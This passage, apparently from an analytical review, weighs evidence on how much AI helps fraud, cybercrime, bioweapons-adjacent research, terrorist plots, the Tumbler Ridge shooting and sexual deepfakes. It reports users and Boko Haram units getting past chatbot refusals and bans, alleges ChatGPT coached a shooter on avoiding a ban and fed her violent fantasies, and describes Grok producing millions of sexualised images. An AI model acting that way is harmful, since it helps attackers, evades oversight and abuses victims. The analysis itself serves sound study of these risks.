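The records from forums and companies largely agree on fraud. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members were using AI to fill junk websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots and write to the victims of romance scams. These schemes already relied on automation because each website or victim brought in so little money.

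Anthropic found a much larger operation of this kind, in which a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters presented as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 per person. Paid workers took the video calls, which Claude could not do.

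More automation does not bring a matching increase in profit. Forum members complained of falling returns and warier victims, and some thought that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of scammers. When many people send more messages to the same potential victims, the number of attempts rises, but each attempt may be less likely to succeed. Anthropic observed a similar weakness in political propaganda. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little visible attention.

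OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not money saved or lost, and a single scammer can use one good script on thousands of people.

### Why the records disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who is in each record and what the researchers looked for.

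| | Anthropic's 832 accounts | Crime forums |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | November 2022 to December 2025, later extended to July 2026 |
| People covered | Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail | People who discuss crime where anyone can join |
| People missing | Undetected users, users of other models, people who use no AI | States, private groups, people who keep their methods to themselves |
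| What it can show | What people tried to do with Claude | What people say about AI, ask for and sell |

The forum research and Anthropic's reports could both be right. Suppose 10,000 people on the forums want to attack computers, and AI helps 100 of them a great deal and the rest not at all. Researchers who read the forums would correctly report that AI had done little for most beginners. Anthropic might catch 50 of the 100 and would correctly report a series of alarming cases, but its records would contain almost nothing about the other 9,900. One small group reached 600 devices in less than six weeks, so the 100 could still matter more than everyone else.

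The companies also publish only some of what they know. Anthropic says that its September cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel. A company has reason to make its models look powerful and its investigators look vigilant, and to leave out embarrassing cases. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that the September document came out while Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, though it is unclear which of these motives that would strengthen. Hughes and colleagues have no AI product to sell, and other academics can apply to use their data. But their conclusions depend on their own reading of the posts, and they are openly sceptical of the industry's claims.

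Hughes and colleagues also argue that if AI greatly helped beginners, somebody on the forums would be selling AI-based attack tools or guides to using them, and they found almost nothing of the kind. This inference is reasonable for methods that people have to buy or learn from one another, but weaker for a general-purpose agent, which a beginner can ask directly. When forum members requested certain automated tools, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. Successful offenders may also keep quiet, and Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to platforms such as Telegram and Discord.

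### Forum discussions from 2026

The data in the first version of the forum study, published in March 2026, ended just before large numbers of criminals began to use Claude for coding, so the researchers may have stopped collecting too soon. They have since extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 discussions, and analysed a new sample of 575.

From January 2026, forum members coded with Claude much as ordinary programmers did. Most used it to write general software that supports an illegal business. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished a project often complained that they couldn't make money from it. Agents mainly handled dull administrative work and ran bots. Hughes and colleagues conclude that only people who already had skills were using AI coding effectively.

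The newer discussions support Anthropic's view that criminals are using AI much more, but not its view that skill has stopped mattering. The extended collection covers the whole period of the 832-account study and most of the period of the September report, and much of it concerns Anthropic's models, so differences in dates and models can't fully explain the disagreement. But complaints may underrepresent beginners who succeed, since they have less reason to post. Anthropic and the forum researchers have both found a busy trade in access to AI accounts, some of it fraudulent. Criminals evidently think AI is worth paying for or stealing, though that doesn't show how much more they can do with it.

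Neither record covers much criminal use of the strongest agents. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, so the attackers in its September report were using weaker models. In a later RAND test, an agent solved every challenge from simple instructions, which suggests that beginners with a good agent may need much less skill than forum members believed in July.

A more decisive study would follow the same offenders before and after they started using AI. CrimeBB goes back far enough to show what many members could do in 2021. A company could check how often its least skilled users completed an attack, rather than how many techniques they tried. Neither Anthropic nor Hughes and colleagues have published such a study.

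### Scientists and dangerous biology

Anthropic's September report also contains five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons work. The people involved were working scientists, not novices, and some were on state-supported projects. Anthropic does not claim that they intended any harm. Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calls the cases "potential plots", a stronger term than Anthropic uses, but also reports that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

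Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned venoms or toxins. All of this work could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as to weapons. Anthropic became suspicious partly because one project was due to take place at a military research institute, and in another the scientist asked Claude to keep the names of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Users in several cases had also disguised their location or gone through resellers to get round Anthropic's ban on customers in their countries, but people do that for many reasons. In 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

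Claude's help varied a good deal. A researcher who worked on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher used weaker models. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about viruses related to smallpox. The filters did not block it because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus.

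The filters also did little to interrupt the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were trained and were studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably tell a good purpose from a bad one in such work, and that companies should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users they have checked. These checks would need to be hard to evade, because the operator of one reseller platform returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it.

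The cases show that trained scientists want this help and will go to some trouble to get it, which fits the argument that experts may benefit from AI before novices do. They are weak evidence of how much AI adds, since a virologist can write a grant application without it, and most of the work of an experiment comes after the application. They also reveal little about intent. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science. In a programme like that, the intention to make a weapon belongs to a few officials, who already have laboratories and trained staff. AI could speed up their work, but they would depend on it much less than the disturbed loner Amodei describes.

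## Attacks and plots in which a chatbot was used

AI companies' records seldom show whether a user went on to attack anyone, but criminal investigations can. Researchers have begun to collect attacks and plots in which the people involved used a chatbot. These cases are closer to actual violence than any experiment could be, but they are few, and most don't show what the attackers would have done without AI.

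### Collections of cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, looked for people who had used AI to prepare violence, leaving out the many militants who use it only for propaganda. Its paper, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), counts at least eleven such terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and analyses twelve plots in all. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning but have not said what for, so the case can't yet be used to judge how much AI helped.

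*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* draws on Broekaert and Webber's (2025) own database of plots and completed attacks from that year. They sort the plotters' uses of AI into three kinds: learning about subjects such as weapons and secrecy, making pictures of the planned attack, and refining a plan by asking follow-up questions. They found a notable rise in such cases, but note that lone attackers had long relied on forums, social media and messaging apps for the same kind of guidance. Some of the plotters may therefore have switched to a more convenient source.

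Cases involving a chatbot would probably become more common even if AI gave plotters no help. If three in ten young people in a country regularly use a chatbot, roughly three in ten young plotters probably do too, and investigators who search a suspect's phone will find the conversations. Attackers take up other consumer technology in the same way. Broekaert and Clarke note that the man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses.

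The known cases are also a small share of all attacks and plots. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report of the EU's police agency, records 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. ICCT's eleven plots span nearly two years and a much larger area. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations may count plots differently and because investigators don't always disclose that a suspect used a chatbot.

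The number of attacks in the EU fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to ASIS, while Broekaert and Webber saw plotters' use of AI rise. Most of the attacks and plots of 2025 involved lone attackers or small groups using simple methods. The fall is some evidence against a large effect of AI on terrorism so far, though policing and politics also change the number of attacks, and arrests rose from 449 to 486. For *In Their Eyes*, Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026) read 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and found a threat that was persistent but not fundamentally transformed. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

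Neither collection can show whether AI makes a plot more likely to succeed, because both contain only cases in which someone used it. A better study would take every known plot in one place and period, record which plotters had used AI, and compare the share of each group that carried out an attack. Even then, twelve cases would be too few. In 2024, attackers completed 34 of the 58 attacks in the EU, or 59%. At that rate, about seven plots in twelve would succeed, and it would take at least eleven successes to make chance an unlikely explanation.

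*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before carrying out a deadly bombing at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The members presumably already had a motive, and they had one another for encouragement, so the chatbot most likely contributed information. Whether it gave them an ability they lacked depends on what they already knew and whether they used the answers, and a record of their research isn't enough to establish either.

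### How Boko Haram organised its use of AI

The fullest evidence of terrorists using AI over a long period comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. The interviewees came from both of the movement's main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. Juelich published her study in July 2026, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study's findings in detail.

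Former members said both factions had set up special units to question chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. These units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps with laptops and taught selected people to use AI. One session was for 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

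The units used AI to identify captured weapons and fix faulty ones, improve explosives, advise on tactics and review attacks afterwards. Former members said that the chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could get around this or switch accounts.

This differs a good deal from what researchers had believed. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, September 2025) still described terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow. Researchers mostly study what terrorist groups put online, which shows their propaganda but little of what happens in their camps. Juelich interviewed people who had been there. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she explains that such interviews take a lot of trust and that she had worked on the group for almost a decade.

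Juelich's study is strong evidence that the group used AI and organised that use, because many people from two rival factions described similar arrangements. She spoke to people about twice each on average, which gave her some chance to notice inconsistencies. The study is much weaker evidence of how much AI helped, and she does not claim to have measured this or to have found attacks that would have been impossible without AI.

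The interviewees' accounts may be unreliable, partly because they were recalling events from earlier years. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, most of what people described took place in 2023 and 2024, and only one person could speak about 2025. People who have left an armed group may also have reasons to exaggerate or to shift responsibility onto others, for example by saying that the AI came up with an idea. Since ordinary fighters couldn't use the tools, some of the accounts may be second-hand.

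The foreign trainers are a bigger obstacle to isolating the effect of AI. A former commander credited AI with making the group's bombs more powerful. But jihadists from other countries had long taught one another about weapons, drones and tactics, and Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI now spreads the same way. If the trainers brought experience as well as laptops, the group's bombs might have improved without any chatbot. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare the group with a similar faction that had the trainers but no AI, and no such faction is known.

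The examples of better tactics have the same weakness. One former fighter said that the group had sent 200 men into battle, lost 60, and learned with the help of AI that 20 would sometimes be enough. AI may have helped the commanders draw that conclusion sooner, but the loss of 60 men might have led them to it anyway.

In another case, fighters from the Islamic State faction asked AI how to jump motorcycles over the army's trenches, as they had seen in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. The group did gain a new ability, which a former member said it used in its next attack. But the deaths suggest that the fighters still needed practice, even with the advice. An armed group can keep trying after failures like these because it can replace the people it loses, but few lone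 attackers could.

Boko Haram had been carrying out attacks for over a decade and would have continued without AI. Its members were already willing, so AI supplied convenience and possibly some ability. Juelich told the news agency AFP that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new compared with the internet. This makes it plausible that AI supplied more than convenience, especially in a camp where a mistake with a weapon can kill. If so, in the formula for expected harm, AI would have raised the chance that an attack succeeded, or the damage it did, more than the number of people who wanted to attack.

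Boko Haram's experience fits Glazzard and colleagues' view that terrorists prefer familiar methods, since the group used AI to improve the kinds of attack it already carried out. It gives less support to the idea that AI lets anybody do an expert's work, because the group still found it worthwhile to train specialists, pay for accounts and bring in outside help. In the accounts Juelich collected, people asked the questions and commanders decided what to do with the answers, so Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that such groups are automating their planning and decisions.

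Some former members were open to weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Juelich treats this as a warning, although the group's use of AI has remained conventional. This is also slight evidence against the objection that few people would choose such weapons, but an interest mentioned in an interview falls far short of a settled plan. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than those of late 2026 and had different safeguards. Juelich did not test whether the group's ways around those safeguards still work.

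### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. More than two dozen others were wounded. She had used ChatGPT for over a year, and the case has become the main test of the claim that a chatbot can help bring about a killing.

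Survivors, relatives of the victims and the government of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. A federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT with most of the redactions removed, and on 8 December the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the conversations. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) and CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* describe the complaint. The table groups the main points by who attests to them.

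| Point | Who says so | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| She killed eight people | Canadian authorities | Established |
| OpenAI banned her account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| She went on using ChatGPT through a second account | OpenAI | Admitted |
| ChatGPT gave her advice about firearms and wrote accounts of imagined killings | The plaintiffs, quoting the conversations | Alleged, but the full logs can confirm the wording |
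| ChatGPT coached her on how to avoid another ban | The plaintiffs, quoting the conversations | Alleged, as above |
| OpenAI's own investigators urged the company to tell the police, and it refused | The plaintiffs | Alleged |

The quotations are stronger evidence than an ordinary allegation, since OpenAI holds the originals and could expose a false one. But the plaintiffs chose them from more than a year of conversations, and have little reason to quote replies in which ChatGPT refused or urged her to get help. Such replies, if there are any, would matter a great deal in judging ChatGPT's influence.

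Even a complete log would not prove that the conversations caused the attack. People can commit school shootings without a chatbot. Such shootings are rare in Canada, but in 2016 a 17-year-old killed four people in La Loche, Saskatchewan (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). That was almost seven years before ChatGPT existed, so it is hard to argue that AI gave Van Rootselaar the basic ability to attack a school.

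The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped her fix a problem with a 3D-printed ammunition magazine, which she is thought to have used, and that it answered a question about the timing of school shootings on the day of the attack. If the first allegation is right, the help may have increased the number of victims, even though she would have attacked without it. That depends on whether she could have solved the problem with a search engine or bought a working part. The answer about timing looks more like a convenience, since she knew the school and its hours.

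Encouragement is the most serious allegation and the hardest to judge. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT predicted in one reply that a certain number of killings would make the shooter "infamous" and "worshipped". According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), she repeatedly asked it for stories in which she carried out shootings. Someone who asks for such stories already has violent fantasies, so the stories may reflect her intent more than they caused it. But more than a year of replies that kept developing the fantasy could plausibly have helped turn it into a settled wish, or at least replaced conversations with people who would have objected. The experiments on flattering chatbots offer only slight support for this because they dealt with everyday quarrels.

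Van Rootselaar may also have had human encouragement. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say the woman talked with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. No court has convicted the woman. If the charge is true, it is harder to say how much of Van Rootselaar's resolve came from ChatGPT, because someone who approved of the plan was talking to her in the same period. That would not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, since encouragement from two sources may be more dangerous than encouragement from one.

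On the present evidence, she could probably have attacked without AI, but nobody can say with confidence whether she would have. The full logs could reduce that uncertainty by showing, for example, whether she or ChatGPT first raised the idea of a real attack, and how far she had got with the magazine before she asked for help. Her other messages and searches would be just as important for comparison.

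A woman is also suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter. OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments concern legal responsibility, so OpenAI could win without a court deciding whether ChatGPT influenced the shooter. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no way of knowing about Tumbler Ridge, because it had noticed the danger signs and closed the account eight months before the attack.

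### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to alert the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss the Californian lawsuits, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia because it involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026). The argument is about where to hold the trial, but it also lists several other things that might have stopped the shooter.

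In a letter to Canadian ministers dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, says that before the ban an automated system picked out the account and people then reviewed it. According to the letter, the reviewers did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before it would go to the police. This does not necessarily contradict the plaintiffs, since investigators may have urged a report while the people who applied the rule decided that the case fell short of it. The plaintiffs also allege, but have not proved, that OpenAI kept quiet because the police would have seen the conversations, exposing the company to enormous liability.

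O'Leary describes several changes:

- A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case to the police.
- Experts in mental health and behaviour help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI will set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.
- It will try harder to detect banned users who come back.

She writes that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules. OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months" before the letter, so it may have had a rule that covered Van Rootselaar while she was still alive. To apply it to her, OpenAI would have had to review accounts it had already banned. Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, later said that OpenAI had agreed to do such a review. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically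 confirm this.

A report to the police might not have prevented the shooting either. Eight months before the attack, the police would have had to find her, take the conversations seriously and have legal grounds to act. But a report would have given them a chance to intervene.

### Conversations as evidence

A would-be attacker who asks a chatbot for advice leaves a written record with a company, unlike someone who reads a library book or a printed manual. Such records can expose a plot beforehand or help convict the plotter later. The risk of exposure counteracts the help the attacker gets. If an AI made an attack 20% more likely to succeed but gave the police a one-in-three chance of stopping it first, the overall chance of success would fall by a fifth.

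Monitoring depends on several steps, and in the Tumbler Ridge case two of them failed. OpenAI's system identified the dangerous user and people reviewed her account, but the company decided not to tell the police and then did not recognise her when she returned. It found her second account only after her name became public. Closing the first account without reporting it may even have made matters worse, because OpenAI lost track of a person it had already identified. Boko Haram's specialists also moved between accounts, so a ban was little more than a nuisance to them.

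Lowering the threshold for reporting users would lead to many more reports of harmless people, because real plotters are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning a killing. A company that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the others would still report about 5,000 harmless people. If it relaxed its criteria to catch five more plotters and its error rate rose to one in 10,000, it would report about 50,000. Many of these would be novelists, worried relatives and people with passing violent thoughts. Some people in the last group might be better off talking about their thoughts without a visit from the police.

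Reviewing conversations also reduces users' privacy. Two ChatGPT users are suing OpenAI over claims that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI thus faces lawsuits both for reviewing conversations too closely and for doing too little about what it found. If the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case are right about OpenAI's motive, liability could also discourage a company from reporting the conversations in which its own product behaved worst. A legal duty to report, or some protection from liability for companies that do, might make them less reluctant, though protection would leave victims with less recourse.

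As evidence after the fact, conversations are more reliable, because investigators already know whom to look at. They can show planning and intent in the suspect's own words, with dates. This is more useful against a plotter whom police arrest in time than against an attacker who dies, as Van Rootselaar did. Getting hold of the record can take a while. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the complaint of British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, that OpenAI would not give the province the conversations, and ten months passed between the shooting and their release in court. (OpenAI says that it gave the Canadian police the second account as soon as it discovered it.)

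When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company keeps a record of the conversations. Police may still find them on the machine, but only once they have a reason to seize it. Publicity about chat logs in court may lead careful plotters to switch to such models, while impulsive ones keep using whatever is on their phones. Future collections of cases would then be skewed toward careless plotters and away from the dangerous ones.

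## Fake sexual images and fraud

If AI makes harm easier anywhere, it should do so in cases like fake sexual images. When someone has an AI make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the image itself is harmful, whereas someone who gets advice from a chatbot on planning an attack still has to find a weapon and use it. The barriers that stop most physical attacks, such as materials, hands-on skill and delivery, hardly exist for these images.

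The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds, in a passage that ASIS International quotes, that easily available AI tools have made it much easier to produce harmful synthetic content in large amounts. This content includes fake images, voices and messages that people use for sexual abuse, extortion and fraud. The Safety Report also finds that individual cases are well established but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Whether people do more harm because the content is easier to make is a separate question, and the answer is clearer for images than for fraud.

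### The work that fakes used to take

People made fake sexual pictures of others long before AI, first by combining photographs in a darkroom and later with programs such as Photoshop. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes how AI made a niche or laborious practice widely accessible. Victims are now more often private people, such as schoolmates or colleagues of the image's maker.

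Publishing fake sexual images has also become easier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, count four steps in the older process, from finding software to posting the result, each of which took some effort. A chatbot built into a social network combines these into one step.

If, to invent a figure, one person in 50 could once make a convincing fake and now anybody can, the number of people able to do it has risen fiftyfold. Skill still matters for the most realistic material, though a bully who wants to humiliate a classmate doesn't need that quality. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that some makers use complex methods that can take months to master.

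### Makers and victims

Many people want to make fake sexual images, so the objection that hardly anyone would want to use the ability, which is serious for bioterrorism, fails here. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about deepfake pornography (a deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person). Some form of perpetration was admitted by 1.8% of respondents, and 2.2% said they had been victims. The perpetration rate equals 18,000 people per million, while Righetti's central assumption for bioterrorism was less than one attempt a year per million able people.

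Both percentages are probably too low, since some offenders won't admit it and some victims never find out. They also predate the newest tools, and they can't show a rise because there is no earlier survey of the same kind. Many more people have seen deepfake pornography than have been victims of it. According to The Guardian's *‘Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions’* (2026), the Safety Report cites a study in which 15% of British adults had seen it.

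### Grok in early 2026

The best evidence that easier access leads to more harm comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where anyone can see the pictures it makes. xAI added image editing in December 2025, and interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared edited pictures himself. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

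Conger and colleagues estimated in the New York Times that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. From a random sample of 20,000 images, the campaign group CCDH estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images of women, men and children, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The three million is not a count of victims, because CCDH's definition included images of people in swimwear or underwear and did not depend on consent.

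On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X announced further restrictions on undressing real people on 14 January. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology platforms, compares samples from before and after the 8 January limit. Fontana and colleagues then collected public conversations with Grok for five weeks from 19 February and checked about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image.

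| Period | Measured by | What they counted | Share of Grok's public images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | About 50% |
| 29 December to 8 January | CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | About 65% |
| 31 December to 8 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
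| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | Sexual images of real people that a user had explicitly requested | About 3%, by conversation |

The fall from 65% to 3% overstates the change because the definitions differ and the last is the narrowest. The two AI Forensics samples are the fairest comparison, and they show a drop of at least four-fifths. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them, but even if all of those conversations had contained an abusive image, the 3% figure would have risen to less than 6%.

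Tools for making fake sexual images had existed for years, so Grok gave determined people little they couldn't already get, but it made such a tool free, familiar and public. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in January. The other leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. These counts are of public images, and many people use other tools in private. Comparing Grok's capabilities with those of other tools would have shown little uplift, without measuring the effect of convenience.

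Many of these users probably had no firm intention to harm anyone. When an act takes a few seconds, people can do it on a passing thought, without going through the steps at which they would usually reconsider. Most arguments about AI and weapons involve a different route to harm, in which a determined person gains a new ability.

However, the episode was not a clean experiment, because Musk's posts advertised the feature just as people were discovering it, and a craze may fade without any restriction. AI Forensics took its second sample in the days around X's announcement of the stricter rules, so those rules can't explain much of the fall it measured. TechSpot also found that the first limit was incomplete, since people who didn't pay could still edit images elsewhere on X.

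Some of the activity may have moved out of public view, to Grok's separate app and website. X's restrictions did not cover these, and AI Forensics found that people could make far more explicit images there than on X. The public counts therefore show that fewer such images appeared on X, which matters to victims because publication is much of the harm, but they don't show how many fewer people made them.

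A small group continued in public. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 confirmed cases to 839 users, 4.2% of the people who had asked Grok for images. Repeat users accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active users for a fifth. This is consistent with restrictions deterring casual users more than persistent ones, but there is no comparable count of users from January to confirm it.

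### Closing a website

Access to one tool or site matters less when users can easily move to another. In spring 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other websites over 48 weeks. They used activity in other kinds of pornography on each site to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the law and the closure of MrDeepfakes. Actual activity stayed at or above that level on all three sites. On one site the increase began before either event, so those events can't have caused all of it. The study also can't show whether deepfake activity fell overall, because the gains elsewhere may have been smaller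 than the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) also found that people kept sharing resources for making such images after the law passed.

Members of a specialist forum have already gone to some trouble to get fake sexual images and will go to more, while many Grok users only had to type a reply on a site they were already using. Restricting mainstream products is therefore likely to prevent more images than closing a specialist site.

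### Images of children

The IWF's figures, often used as evidence of an explosion, show uneven growth. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos from each year's total shows that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. IWF's analysts think some makers switched from pictures to video as better video models became available.

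The number of still images then rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the average for a half-year in 2025 and about 1.8 times the average for a half-year in 2024.

IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. One large collection can change a year's figure. The count of AI-made images may also be too low, because many no longer have the polished look that once made them recognizable, and analysts may mistake some for photographs. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, AI-made images were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025. AI had therefore added little to the total, but a percentage of images is a poor measure of the harm to a child who had never been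 photographed for such images before.

Reports from children are closer to a count of victims. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. The service received 420 reports of images that children believed somebody had faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the rate roughly doubled. Some of the fakes may not have involved AI, and the increase may partly reflect more children having heard of the service, but it fits the other evidence.

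### Phishing messages

In fraud, AI can produce the whole message, but the victim still has to believe it and hand over money. Phishing, or tricking people into opening a harmful link or revealing a password, is the easiest part of fraud to test.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, an early experiment with 112 people, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that GPT-4's emails did worse than those people had written using a set of rules about what makes a message convincing. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on a link in GPT-4's emails, compared with 69–79% for the human ones. By late 2024 the gap had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email:

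| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person making corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between AI and the experts is nearly 30 percentage points, so the identical scores don't establish that the two were equally good. The advantage over spam is too large to be luck, but it comes from personalisation, which the human experts also provided. AI reduces the labour involved, because software can research thousands of victims while a person has to research each one separately. Its main effect is therefore on the number of attempts, N, rather than on the chance that each succeeds.

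In 2025, Reuters and Heiding tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails work on some people but not that AI made them more effective. All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. They also measured clicks, not financial losses, and someone who clicks may still notice the deception before losing any money, or a bank may stop the payment.

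### Fraud losses

Official loss figures don't isolate the part due to AI. The FBI's annual internet crime reports show losses, mostly from fraud, rising from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Losses almost tripled in the three years before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, then doubled in the three years after. AI could have caused part of the later rise, since growth might have slowed more without it, but the totals alone don't show that it did.

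Reported fraud losses also depend on who complains. Many victims are too ashamed to report a fraud or don't know where to report it, so a publicity campaign can raise the total without any new crime. A few very large losses, or a fashion for investing in cryptocurrency, can also raise it.

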